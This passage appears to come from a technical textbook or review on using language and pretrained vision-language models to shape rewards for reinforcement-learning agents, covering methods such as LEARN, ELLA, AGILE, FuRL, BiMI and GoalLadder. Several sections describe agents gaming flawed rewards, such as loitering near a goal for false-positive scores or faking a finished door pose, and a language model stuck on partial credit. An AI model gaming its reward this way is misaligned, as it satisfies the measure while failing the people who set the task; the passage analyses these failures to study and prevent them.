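which lies between −1 and 1. A potential of −0.2 means that the network gives a 40% probability of a match, and 0.8 means 90%. The agent receives the change in this potential at every step, multiplied by a weight that the researchers tuned on other tasks. Because the potential depends on past actions, they added the action counts to the state in their proof that the best policy stays the best. Their proof doesn't deal with the potential at the end of an episode.

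Goyal and colleagues tested LEARN on 15 tasks in the game. Each task required the agent to get from a fixed start to a fixed goal, where it received a reward of 1. Workers wrote three descriptions of each task, and the researchers trained PPO for 500,000 steps with and without the language bonus. The average number of successful episodes rose from 903 without the bonus to 1,529 with it. The researchers call this a 60% improvement, but it works out to 69%. With the bonus, the agent reached 903 successes after about 358,000 steps. Learning was significantly faster on 11 tasks, significantly slower on one, and about the same on three.

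The content of the descriptions seems to have mattered. For one task, two descriptions that told the agent to go left and then down the ladder significantly sped up learning, while another that left out the ladder didn't. With the instruction "climb down the ladder", the network's score rose with the share of "down" actions and fell with the share of each other action. The network received the actions only as numbers, so it had learned from the clips which number went with the word "down".

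LEARN doesn't use the screen image, however, so it can't detect whether there is a ladder under the agent or make use of "avoid the skulls". It also ignores the order of the actions, so it treats "left, then down" and "down, then left" as the same. The word "jump" was a particular problem, probably because players usually jump while moving and people use the same word for jumping left, right and straight up. The task on which the bonus slowed learning had descriptions like "Jump once then down".

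The only baseline was PPO without a bonus. It completed hundreds of episodes on average, so the result mostly shows that language can speed up learning when the agent can already succeed by chance.

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020) dealt with the missing screen in a later system, *PixL2R*, which scores video frames of a simulated robot arm against a description such as "push the green button". A network could get most answers right just by checking whether the named object was in the picture, so they paired many of the videos with descriptions of another object in the same scene. The network then had to tell which object the robot was using. One version also learned to give higher scores as a correct attempt neared completion, so its score measured progress more directly. The language reward sped up learning when added to either sparse rewards or hand-designed rewards for partial progress.

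### ELLA: simple instructions inside a complex one

*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) gives an agent a small bonus for completing simpler instructions that help with its task. When the agent has to "put the red ball next to the green key", for example, it gets a bonus for completing "go to the red ball". This approach takes advantage of the fact that people can easily label whether an agent has completed a simple step, such as picking up a mug, while it is harder to collect examples of whole tasks, such as making coffee in many different kitchens.

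ELLA uses two classifiers. One predicts, from what the agent sees, whether the agent has just completed a given simple instruction. The researchers trained it in advance on 15,000 short episodes generated by a program that can play the game. About 2,000 would have been enough, but with 100 the classifier was right only 66% of the time and the agent failed to learn properly.

The other classifier learns during training which simple instructions are relevant to the full task. At first it treats all of them as relevant, so the agent earns a bonus for completing any of them. Whenever the agent finishes the full task, the software records which simple instructions it completed and keeps only those common to the successful episodes of that task. One successful episode might include an unnecessary trip to a blue box, but later ones probably won't, so the instruction to go there would be dropped.

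The agent can earn the bonus λ only once per simple instruction in each episode. If it completes the full task, the software subtracts all the bonuses at the last step, so a success is worth exactly as much as before. If the agent fails, it keeps them. Mirchandani and colleagues could have cancelled the bonuses after failures too, but a failed episode would then be worth nothing, however much progress the agent had made. Instead, they make the bonus small enough that no failure can be worth more than a success:

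λ < γ^*H* × *r*_*H* / *n*

Here *H* is the maximum length of an episode, *r*_*H* is the reward for succeeding at the last step, and *n* is the number of simple instructions. In the researchers' one-room task, with 128 steps, 36 simple instructions and γ = 0.99, success earns 2 at the last step and nearly 20 if immediate. The limit on λ is then about 0.015, which is very cautious. The researchers suggest raising it when the designer knows that a good agent finishes sooner or that few simple instructions apply.

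In three runs per method, ELLA learned faster than plain PPO on four of six tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with artificial English instructions. In one task, the agent had to find a key before it could open a locked door, and ELLA's bonus for picking up keys helped it complete a step that random exploration rarely did. ELLA didn't help when the full tasks were only slightly harder than the simple instructions. It helped only marginally on a task with over a million possible instructions, because the agent seldom saw the same one twice and couldn't learn what its successes had in common.

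LEARN did poorly in these tests. The objects were in new places in every episode, so the share of "left" or "forward" moves was a poor sign of whether the agent was doing the right thing. LEARN had also been trained on simple instructions but had to score complex ones.

Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with RIDE, a method that uses no language and rewards an agent for actions that change its surroundings a lot. On the task with over a million instructions, both methods sped up learning, and adding their bonuses together worked better still. On the locked-door task, the combination wasn't significantly better than either method alone.

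### AGILE: learning what a finished task looks like

LEARN and ELLA add a bonus to a reward that the designer has already programmed. For an instruction like "build an L-like shape from red blocks", even the reward for finishing is hard to program, because the shape can be anywhere and face any direction. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) used examples of finished tasks to train a network that provides this reward. The examples show only the result, so nobody has to demonstrate how to achieve it.

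AGILE trains a policy and a reward network together. The reward network learns to classify whether a state satisfies an instruction. Its positive examples pair instructions with correct final states, and its negative examples pair instructions with states the agent has reached. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the network's estimated probability that the state satisfies the instruction is above 0.5.

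Once the agent gets good at the task, this teaches the network to output "no" for correct results. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the agent's states by the network's score and left the top ones, which were probably correct, out of its training. Leaving out 75% worked best. When they left out fewer, the agent learned faster at first but got worse later.

In a grid world with 990 instructions about the positions of coloured blocks, the AGILE agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent with access to the true reward and an additional training objective reached 99.9%. AGILE needed more than 100,000 examples for its best result, and reached 60% with 8,000. It did just as well on instructions that the researchers had held back from training, so it hadn't simply memorised the training instructions. On shapes such as the L, people judged 92% of its attempts correct with four blocks on the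 grid, but only 24% with eight, where the extra blocks got in the way.

The reward network was also useful after the environment changed. When the researchers made the red squares immovable, success on instructions about them fell from 98% to 52%. Further training with the same reward network, now frozen, raised it to 69%. The network still applied because "above the blue square" meant the same thing, even though the agent had to achieve it differently.

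AGILE learned faster than the same algorithm trained on the true reward alone, even though 20 to 50% of the rewards it gave early in training were false positives. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these mistakes helped because they gave the agent easy rewards to learn from before it could do the task properly. The network corrected the mistakes over time, since any wrong state that the agent kept reaching became another negative example.

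### When partial matches stop an agent from finishing

False positives can be much more harmful when nothing corrects them. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that language rewards often slow learning because they reinforce partial matches. An instruction usually requires specific actions and specific objects or places, in a specific order. Even a short instruction like "cut down the tree" names both an action and an object, and an agent might get only one of them right.

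A typical reward model gives a single score for how well an agent's behaviour matches an instruction. It learns from examples to score matches high and mismatches low, and behaviour that is half right tends to score in between. The designer can't tell from the score alone whether the agent did half of what the instruction said, or did all of it and the score reflects the model's uncertainty. Many of these models are also not very sensitive to word order or the order of events.

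Huang and colleagues support this with an argument about how fast a policy converges. They divide policies into those that reach the goal, those that match part of the instruction but never reach the goal, and the rest, which earn nothing. Let *p*_G, *p*_L and *p*₀ be the probabilities of these groups, and let *G*_G and *G*_L be the average total rewards of the first two. The expected reward is then

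*p*_L × *G*_L + *p*_G × *G*_G = (1 − *p*₀) × *G*_L + *p*_G × (*G*_G − *G*_L)

The second form follows because the three probabilities add up to 1. The difference *G*_G − *G*_L is what the agent gains by reaching the goal instead of stopping at a partial match. If reaching the goal earns 1 and a partial match earns nothing, this gain is 1. If a partial match earns 0.8, the gain is only 0.2, so the agent has much less reason to go on. The term with *G*_L rewards the agent for any match with the instruction, whether or not it leads to the goal.

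This makes the slowdown plausible but doesn't prove it. Both terms in their formula for the policy update multiply the same gradient, so the formula doesn't show that partial rewards push the policy in the wrong direction. They also assume that the software predicts the same average return in every situation and that a policy that partly follows the instruction never reaches the goal. The experiments are stronger evidence.

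### Three reward rules in Montezuma's Revenge

The researchers used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* and took step-by-step instructions from game forums. Their baseline was PPO with random network distillation (RND), the novelty bonus described earlier. They added a language reward from a neural network that classified whether the agent's play matched the current sentence. They trained the network on annotated clips collected for LEARN and used altered instructions as examples of mismatches.

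A failure with this network could simply mean that it was a bad network, so they also simulated language rewards with a program that compared the agent's actions and states with correct solutions. The program used three rules:

- *Exact matching* pays 1 for completing a sentence of the instruction fully and in the right order.
- *Partial matching* also pays 0.5 when the agent gets only some of a sentence right, but still requires the sentences in order.
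- *Order ignored* pays for full and partial matches in any order.

The table shows how quickly the agents learned, averaged over ten runs per room. The score measures how many wins an agent collected during training, so an agent that succeeds early scores higher.

| Language reward added to PPO with RND | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
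| Learned network | 0.174 | all failed | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| Exact matching | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| Partial matching | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Order ignored | 0.152 | all failed | all failed | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Partial matching did much worse than no language at all, and ignoring the order was worse still. In room A2, the agent has to fetch a key and then return to a locked door near its starting point. When order didn't matter, it kept walking to the door for a reward it could earn straight away, and never got the key.

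Even exact matching helped only in room A1. In room A2, the agent rewarded through exact matching was significantly slower than the agent with no language reward. The instruction was to climb down a ladder, but the agent without language had found that it could jump off the ledge instead. An instruction that describes one of many good solutions can discourage an agent from using the others.

These results don't contradict the theorem that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent can get stuck long before it finds that policy. The rewards also may not have satisfied the theorem's conditions. The agent received them for matches, and Huang and colleagues claim only that such rewards are approximately potential-based. With true potential differences, an agent that made partial progress and then undid it would lose the reward it had gained.

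The size of the rewards probably made things worse. The language reward had the same weight and maximum per step as the reward for finishing the room, so completing one sentence could be worth as much as reaching the goal. With five sentences, ELLA's rule would require each to be worth less than a fifth of the reward for finishing. Runs with a smaller weight would have been a useful test, but the paper reports none.

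The learned network may also have done poorly because it was inaccurate. In the researchers' own tests, even the best version was wrong about a third of the time when it reported a match. Still, agents trained with it moved around room A2 in much the same way as those trained with simulated partial matching, which suggests that partial matches were a large part of the problem.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also concludes from the same simulations that, when a designer sets the threshold for giving a reward, missing some real progress is probably safer than rewarding progress that didn't happen. A model that never detects a match gives no language reward, and an agent without that reward scored 0.550. False positives brought the average down to 0.183 or less. The paper also finds that false positives are common in the scores of pretrained vision-language models.

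Recent work has found a similar problem when language models themselves are trained by reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained a small model to write responses that met two requirements, such as starting with a verb. Rewarding responses that met only one requirement could leave the model stuck producing those. The paper's theory predicts this when the model is initially much more likely to get a task partly right than fully right, which is also when partial credit seems most appealing. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) rewards a model for reaching intermediate results in its reasoning. Using these rewards directly can lead to worse final answers, so the method adjusts them to keep the best policies the same as under a reward for the final answer alone.

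### Which details an instruction can leave out

People rarely write down every step, so Huang and colleagues also tested incomplete instructions. In one version of the simulated instructions, they skipped some intermediate steps. In the other, they kept the sequence of places but removed all the actions, so "climb down the ladder" became roughly "to the ladder".

Leaving steps out of the instructions made no significant difference to how quickly the agent learned, but removing all the actions from them made learning slower and less consistent. Huang and colleagues think the agent can infer a missing step from the steps before and after it, but has to learn a missing kind of information from scratch.

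For the coffee robot, this suggests that "pick up the cup, then press the button" could be good enough without mentioning the spout, while "cup, spout, button, table" might not be. The finding comes from simulated instructions in one game, so it is more of a hint for writing instructions than a rule. It also depends on the missing step being easy to find. If the robot would almost never put the cup under the spout by chance, leaving out that step could seriously hinder learning.

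### Choosing a fair baseline

Huang and colleagues say their evidence is limited to a few rooms of one game and the harm may depend on how hard the task is. They write that language agents learned faster than the baseline in the easiest room, A1, but in their table this is clear only for exact matching. The learned network scored slightly below the baseline there, and partial matching scored slightly above it but failed in half its runs. They also expect less harm when the agent has few actions to choose from, and they think even a flawed language reward can be worthwhile when free exploration would be dangerous, as with a real robot.

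One proposal is to score the action, the object and the order separately, so that a partial match can be distinguished from a weak full match. Another, from the same researchers, is to use language to select whole episodes that followed the instruction and train on those, instead of rewarding the agent at every step.

Their result in room A2 is the most useful for judging other work. PPO alone failed in every run. PPO with the exact-matching reward succeeded in every run and scored 0.287, but PPO with a novelty bonus and no language also succeeded in every run and scored 0.633. Without the novelty-bonus agent in the experiment, the task would have seemed impossible without language.

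Huang and colleagues conclude that earlier positive results for language rewards may be due to weak baselines. They didn't rerun LEARN or test its 15 tasks with a novelty bonus, so for LEARN this is only a possibility. To settle the question for a new method, a designer needs at least four sets of runs: the basic algorithm alone, with a novelty bonus, with the language reward, and with both. If the language reward beats the basic algorithm but not the novelty bonus, the agent may have needed only a better way to explore.

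## Letting pretrained models score the agent's progress

LEARN, ELLA and AGILE relied on networks that researchers trained on examples from the agent's own environment. Models pretrained on huge collections of images and text already associate many words with the appearance of the things they describe, so a designer can try using one to score the agent's progress without collecting those examples. The designer can measure how similar each camera image is to the task sentence, have a model grade or compare the agent's behaviour, or have a language model write the reward function as code.

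### Comparing each image with the task sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the other does the same for a text. OpenAI trained them together so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. If *u* is the embedding of the camera image and *v* is the embedding of the instruction, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

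cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / ( ‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖ )

The score is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of their Euclidean lengths, so it lies between −1 and 1. For the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the score is 4/5 = 0.8.

The designer supplies only a sentence and a camera that shows the relevant objects. Each score takes little compute. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) reports about 5 milliseconds per image on one GPU.

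### Asking a model to grade or compare

Researchers can judge behaviour more directly by asking a vision-language model questions. The simplest approach is to ask at the end of an episode whether the robot has finished the task. For more detail, they can ask what percentage of the task is complete in each frame of a video.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found that asking a model to estimate a robot's progress from video frames fails if the frames are in order, because the model tends to give steadily rising percentages whatever the robot did. Their method, GVL, therefore shuffles every frame except the first, which stays in place to show where the video starts, since a video of a drawer opening looks just as plausible backwards. GVL sends 30 frames to a model such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which needs no extra training. The designer supplies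 the task instruction and can add example videos with the correct percentages.

The designer can also show the model two images and ask which is closer to the goal. This gives no absolute score, so the software has to combine many answers into a ranking.

Answering these questions takes much longer than computing a similarity score. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, even a small vision-language model took about 2 seconds to describe one image. The coffee robot's three-minute attempt has 1,800 steps, so scoring an image at every step would take 9 seconds with CLIP and about an hour with the vision-language model. Designers therefore tend to question the model once per episode, or only about selected images.

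### Having a language model write the reward

If a language model instead writes the reward function as code, the model only has to run before or between training runs. An early example is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which uses GPT-4. The designer gives the system a task description, the simulator's source code and a *fitness function* that measures how well a finished policy does the task. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each. GPT-4 then receives the reward function whose policy scored highest on the fitness function, with a text summary of how each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

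Five rounds of this, repeated from scratch five times, produce 400 reward functions per task, and nearly all of them need their own training run. Eureka was practical because its simulator ran on GPUs, up to a thousand times faster than usual.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. The paper's headline claim is that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, but this seems to include ties. The expert rewards were a strong baseline because the researchers used training settings tuned for them. But Eureka could pick the best of hundreds of rewards by their measured fitness, while the experts' rewards were not chosen through such a search.

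*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need a fitness function. The designer describes the robot and objects as Python classes, lists some useful functions and states the goal. After each training run, a person can comment on videos of the policy, and the language model rewrites the reward code. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the policies did about as well as those trained on expert rewards, or better. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%.

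Reward code needs the positions of objects as input. A simulator provides them exactly, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, point out that this information is often unavailable on real robots. When a designer can supply it, the code takes very little compute to run, and a person can read and correct it. A pretrained model that scores camera images doesn't need the positions, but its mistakes are harder to spot.

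### When waiting pays more than finishing

Suppose the coffee robot receives the similarity score as a reward at every step, plus 1 when the coffee is on the table, which ends the episode. While the robot holds the cup just above the table, the image looks enough like "a cup of coffee on the table" to score 0.3. The robot can collect this false positive at every step. If it holds the cup there for 100 steps, it earns 100 × 0.3 = 30, compared with 20 × 0.3 + 1 = 7 if it puts the cup down after 20 steps.

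Finishing would earn more than loitering only if the reward for success exceeded 24. Discounting at γ = 0.99 doesn't solve the problem, because loitering still earns 19.0 and finishing earns 6.3. If the designer multiplies the similarity score by 0.05, loitering earns 1.5 and finishing earns 1.3 without discounting, so even a small weight may not be enough.

Rewarding the robot only for changes in the score removes the incentive to wait. If the score starts at 0.1 and reaches 0.3 at the table, the robot receives a total reward of 0.2 on the way there, and then 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for each step it waits.

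This is the potential-based shaping described in the previous section, with the similarity score as the potential, so the same guarantee and conditions apply. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even if the designer keeps improving the potential during training.

### Similarity scores that made learning worse

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity scores on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. The agent received a reward of 1 for success, and most versions added a similarity score with a weight of 0.05. The score came from LIV, a model similar to CLIP but adapted for robotics. The table shows success rates averaged over the ten tasks, with five runs each.

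| Training method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37% |
| Similarity score only (from CLIP) | 0% |
| Success reward and similarity score | 28% |
| The same, taking turns with a second agent | 54% |
| FuRL | 76% |

Adding the raw score made the agent perform worse than it did with no help. In the door task, the robot moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, but never touched the handle. The image looked right, so the robot stayed there and never found the real reward.

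FuRL deals with this in two ways. A second agent, which learns from the success reward alone, takes turns controlling the robot within each episode. This can move the robot away from a place where the first agent is stuck. FuRL also trains two small networks that adjust the embeddings. For an image *p* from a successful attempt and an image *n* from a failed one, these networks minimise

max( 0, *r*(*n*) − *r*(*p*) + δ )

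This term is zero once the successful image scores at least δ higher than the failed one. A similar term makes later images in a successful attempt score higher than earlier ones. Before the first success, FuRL instead ranks images by how close they are to a photo of the goal, which the designer has to supply. Without the photo, the average success rate was 70%.

Much of the improvement didn't come from the pretrained model's scores. Taking turns with a second agent nearly doubled the success rate without correcting the score. A version of FuRL without the pretrained features also did better than the success reward alone, though worse than full FuRL. When the goal was in a new place in every episode, FuRL's lead over the success reward narrowed, with success rates of 65% and 50%.

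None of the methods solved the two tasks in which the robot had to grasp an object and then take it somewhere, the kind of task where an agent most needs help. Fu and colleagues didn't compare FuRL with a novelty bonus, although they suggest one as another way to find the first success.

*LaGEA* (2025) uses the pretrained model's scores only while the agent is failing, and gives them less weight as it improves. This can stop bad scores from spoiling a good policy, but the agent still depends on the model at the start, when it has no successes to correct the model's errors.

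### Why false positives can do more harm than misses

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* includes the missing comparison with a novelty bonus. The study tested agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which an agent must visit objects in a given order. One of the models that scored the agents' progress was PixL2R, Goyal and colleagues' video-scoring system, rebuilt on a pretrained vision-language model.

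The researchers first tested whether the scoring models could detect mismatches between recordings and instructions. They played recordings backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps, and cut off the second step. The models still gave these mismatched pairs high scores. During training in *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

The paper then argues that rewarding a failure is worse than missing a success. It treats the judge's score as a forecast of future reward. Suppose success is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the coffee robot is 100 steps from success, the correct forecast is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. If the judge wrongly labels the cup as full, making success seem only 10 steps away, the forecast is 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90.

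A forecast *h* is *pessimistic* if in every state *s* it satisfies

*h*(*s*) ≤ max over actions of E[ *R* + γ *h*(*s*′) ]

so that the promise made in one state never exceeds what the agent can get by taking its best action and relying on the forecast in the next state. For pessimistic forecasts, earlier theory gives a smaller upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. A single overestimate can break the condition and raise the bound, but missed successes leave it unchanged. This shows that false positives can do more harm in the worst case, but not that they always do.

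In a simulated test, false positives also lowered scores more than misses did, but the test didn't use equal amounts of the two errors. The researchers removed a percentage of the correct rewards in one condition and added small false rewards to the same percentage of the whole map in the other. Most of the map isn't a subgoal, so there were probably many more false rewards than missing ones.

### Paying once, and only when the judge is confident

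The paper's remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous score with a single payment when the score passes a high threshold *q*. The designer sets *q* using examples of correct behaviour, so that a chosen share of them would pass. The reward for fulfilling instruction *l* is

max( 1[score ≥ *q*] − *p*(*l*), 0 )

where the first term is 1 if the score passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and *p*(*l*) is how often the judge reported that instruction as fulfilled in the previous round of training. If it reported "climb the ladder" at 40% of all steps, the reward falls from 1 to 0.6. The idea is that a judge that reports success all the time is probably wrong.

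The table shows the results with PixL2R as the judge. Higher is better, but the three columns use different scales.

| Reward added to PPO | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity score and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
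| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The paper reports that BiMI improved on the original PixL2R reward by 67% on average. The original reward is a weak baseline, because agents trained with it did worse in all three games than agents trained without a language reward. BiMI alone never scored as high as the novelty bonus alone.

Combining BiMI with the novelty bonus beat the novelty bonus alone by about 50% in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is good evidence that the language reward added something. In Minigrid the difference was small, and in Crafter the combination did worse than plain PPO. The pattern was the same with a second judge.

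### Ranking images instead of trusting one score

These experiments used fairly small models, but larger ones make similar mistakes. *SOLE-R1* (2026) tested general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini as judges for robot training. The models failed mainly because the robot found behaviour that raised its predicted progress without completing the task. Common errors included missing brief events and giving moderate scores when objects were close to the goal or lined up with it.

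In *GoalLadder*, Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) assume that a judge will make such mistakes and try to average them out. Their system keeps up to ten images from the agent's own experience as candidate goals. Every 500 steps in the robot tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash compares five new images with the current best candidate, and the system adds any image the model prefers to the list. The model also compares five pairs of candidates.

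Each candidate has a rating like a chess player's. Candidate *i*'s expected result against candidate *j* is

*E*ᵢ = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ)/*C*) )

where *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ are their ratings and *C* sets the scale. After each comparison, the rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. One wrong answer therefore moves a rating by a limited amount, and later comparisons can correct it.

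The agent's reward is minus the distance between its current image and the best candidate image, measured in an embedding that the system learns from the agent's images. The agent loses reward at every step until it matches the candidate, so it has no incentive to wait nearby. The goal can then move to a later stage of the task, for example from an image of the gripper near the drawer to one of the drawer open.

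Over seven simulated tasks with three runs each, GoalLadder reached about 95% success. The next best method, which trains a reward network on the model's comparisons, reached about 45%. Both methods had the same query limit, which probably favored GoalLadder because the other method needs more answers. A stronger comparison is with an agent trained on the benchmark's own reward, which GoalLadder nearly matched overall and beat at opening a drawer without receiving that reward.

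On the robot tasks, GoalLadder needed about 4,500 questions. The method only works if a single image can show whether the task is complete. It wouldn't work for "stir the coffee", because a cup looks much the same before and after stirring.

### Rewording the question for the judge

A designer with a few recordings of the task can correct the judge before training begins. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, introduce Demo2Reward, which uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to reword the judge's instruction. It cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning but end at different points, and a person labels which ones show a finished task. One vision-language model judges the clips. A second model sees examples of its mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which the system keeps if it improves

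(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority, but it also means that a judge that always outputs "no" scores 1.00, almost as much as the perfect 1.01. The researchers therefore run the search ten times, with 100 proposals per run, and keep the best result.

In a task where the robot puts a can in a bin, the judge accepted all of the finished clips but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones when given the original instruction. With the reworded instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the finished clips and none of the unfinished ones. The system chose the wording using these same clips, so the error rates on new videos could be higher.

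Some of the new instructions added useful details, such as an object's colour and shape. One described a blue stick as red, apparently because the scoring model identified it as red. So the wording that works best for scoring is not always an accurate description of the task.

Demo2Reward also improved training. In four simulated tasks, it did better than the same judge with its original instruction, GVL, and two other pretrained judges. On one task, it came close to training on the true reward. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, it matched a hand-written success test and, after about 100 episodes, had a success rate 20% higher than with the original instruction.

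The policies also learned from the demonstrations, so they didn't have to find the task by chance. These results show that a better question can make a judge accurate enough to replace the success reward, but not that it helps an agent that has never seen the task done.

### Testing judges on failures as well as successes

Reward-Zero tries to improve the cheap similarity score without demonstrations. It calculates

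Φ = 0.7 × (similarity to the goal sentence) − 0.3 × (similarity to the first image)

so the robot gains by changing the scene as well as by approaching the goal. Zhang and colleagues tested this on images from six successful attempts at five tasks, taken at 0%, 33%, 66% and 100% completion. The score rose between 13 of the 18 consecutive pairs, or 72%. Two versions of a slower method, in which a model first described each image in words, got 12 right. That is a difference of one pair, and guessing would get about nine. The clear advantage of Reward-Zero is speed.

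Wording mattered here too. When the goal was an action, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle", the describing model tended to repeat it even for images from the start of the attempt, so the researchers used end states instead, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". Small objects were also a problem. In one task, the peg the robot had to insert was only about 7 pixels long in the image given to CLIP.

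The evidence that the score improves training is thin. The paper shows learning curves for only one task, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target. The baseline for that task already had a hand-written reward for partial progress. The full reward also includes a bonus at every step near the goal. With the paper's suggested settings, a robot can earn 0.25 per step by staying where its score equals the threshold, which brings back the loitering problem.

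The 72% figure also doesn't measure false positives, because all the images come from successful attempts. A judge could get every pair right and still give a high score to a robot that picks up the wrong object.

Liang and colleagues trained Robometer, a vision-language model, on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. For a successful recording, the model learns to predict how much of the video has passed, so the frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. Elapsed time is a poor measure of progress in failed attempts, because a robot may make progress and then drop the object. The model therefore learns to predict which of two recordings is better as well. Some pairs contrast a success with a failure, others include a robot correctly following a different instruction, and others include a video that partly runs backwards.

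The researchers compared versions of the model on recordings from new places. The first column shows how well the model's scores rise during successful attempts, and the second shows how well its final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. A perfect model would get 1 in both columns.

| Training | Progress in successes | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
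| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The three versions recognise successes equally well, but the second column shows that the first is much worse at recognising failures, which is what matters when the attempts come from an untrained agent.

On a real robot arm, training with Robometer raised a pretrained policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes. With RoboReward, an earlier model of the same kind, the success rate reached 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 trials. The test did not compare either model with a person marking each attempt as a success or failure.

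Robometer was compared with a success-only reward in simulation, where its agents learned two new tasks with two to four times less experience. The researchers chose these tasks because agents would eventually learn them from the success-only reward too. The real robot also already succeeded a fifth of the time before training. In both cases, Robometer sped up learning for agents that could already find the reward, which is easier than helping one that never succeeds.

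## Using language to set subgoals and recognise novelty

A novelty bonus gives an agent something to learn from before it finds the task's reward, but the designer has to decide what counts as new. The designer can use language for this by treating two states that fit the same description as one. Language can also supply subgoals for the agent to try, even if nobody has written instructions for the task.

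### New images of the same situation

Suppose the coffee robot earns a bonus for every state it hasn't visited before. Its arm can be in 1,000 positions, the cup in three places, and the tank either full or empty, which makes 6,000 states. The robot can collect 1,000 bonuses just by waving its arm. If it instead earns a bonus for each new description, such as "the cup is under the spout and the tank is full", there are only six descriptions, and the robot has to move the cup or fill the tank to earn another bonus.

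Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, give the example of an agent that has to make an omelet in a large house. A bonus for new states rewards it for visiting every room, even though it would do better to stay in the kitchen and use the stove. The problem is worse if the agent sees through a camera, because the same room looks different from every angle.

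Descriptions also leave things out. The robot gets no bonus for moving its hand closer to the cup, because the description stays the same until the cup moves. If the robot rarely touches the cup by chance, a bonus based only on descriptions is also a sparse reward.

### L-NovelD: a bonus for new descriptions

Mu and colleagues added language to two existing exploration methods and compared each with its original version. One of them, NovelD, rewards an agent for moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. The language version, L-NovelD, adds a second bonus that does the same for descriptions. If ℓₜ is the description at step *t*, this bonus is

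max( *N*(ℓₜ) − α *N*(ℓₜ₋₁), 0 ) × 1[ℓₜ is new in this episode]

where *N* measures how unfamiliar a description is, using random network distillation on the text. The last factor is 1 the first time a description occurs in an episode and 0 after that.

Suppose α is 0.5, "the door is closed" has a novelty of 0.2, and "the door is open" has a novelty of 0.9. Opening the door earns a bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. Closing it earns nothing, and neither does opening it again, so the agent can't keep collecting the bonus by opening and closing the door. Over many episodes, the novelty of an open door falls, and the agent has to do something else to earn a bonus.

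The agent also keeps the original bonus for new states, which encourages it to move around until it reaches something with a new description. When Mu and colleagues removed the state bonus, the agent performed worse.

### L-AMIGo: a teacher that proposes goals in words

The other method, AMIGo, trains two networks together: a teacher that proposes goals and a student that gets a reward of 1 for reaching each one. The teacher earns a reward if the student needs at least *t*\* steps, and a penalty if the student gets there sooner or not at all. AMIGo raises *t*\* as the student improves, so the teacher has to keep finding goals that are difficult but possible. The teacher also shares the reward when the student completes the real task.

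In the original AMIGo, each goal is a location on the map. This works for "go to the door" but can't express "kill the minotaur". In L-AMIGo, the goals are descriptions that the student has seen during training, and the student succeeds when it reaches a state with the proposed description.

Some descriptions are impossible in a given episode. The teacher can't usefully propose "go to the red door" if every door is yellow. L-AMIGo therefore splits the teacher into a *policy network*, which learns which goals are worth proposing, and a *grounding network*, which estimates whether a goal is achievable from the starting state. The probability of proposing goal ℓ in state *s* is proportional to

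*p*_ground(ℓ | *s*) × *p*_policy(ℓ | *s*)

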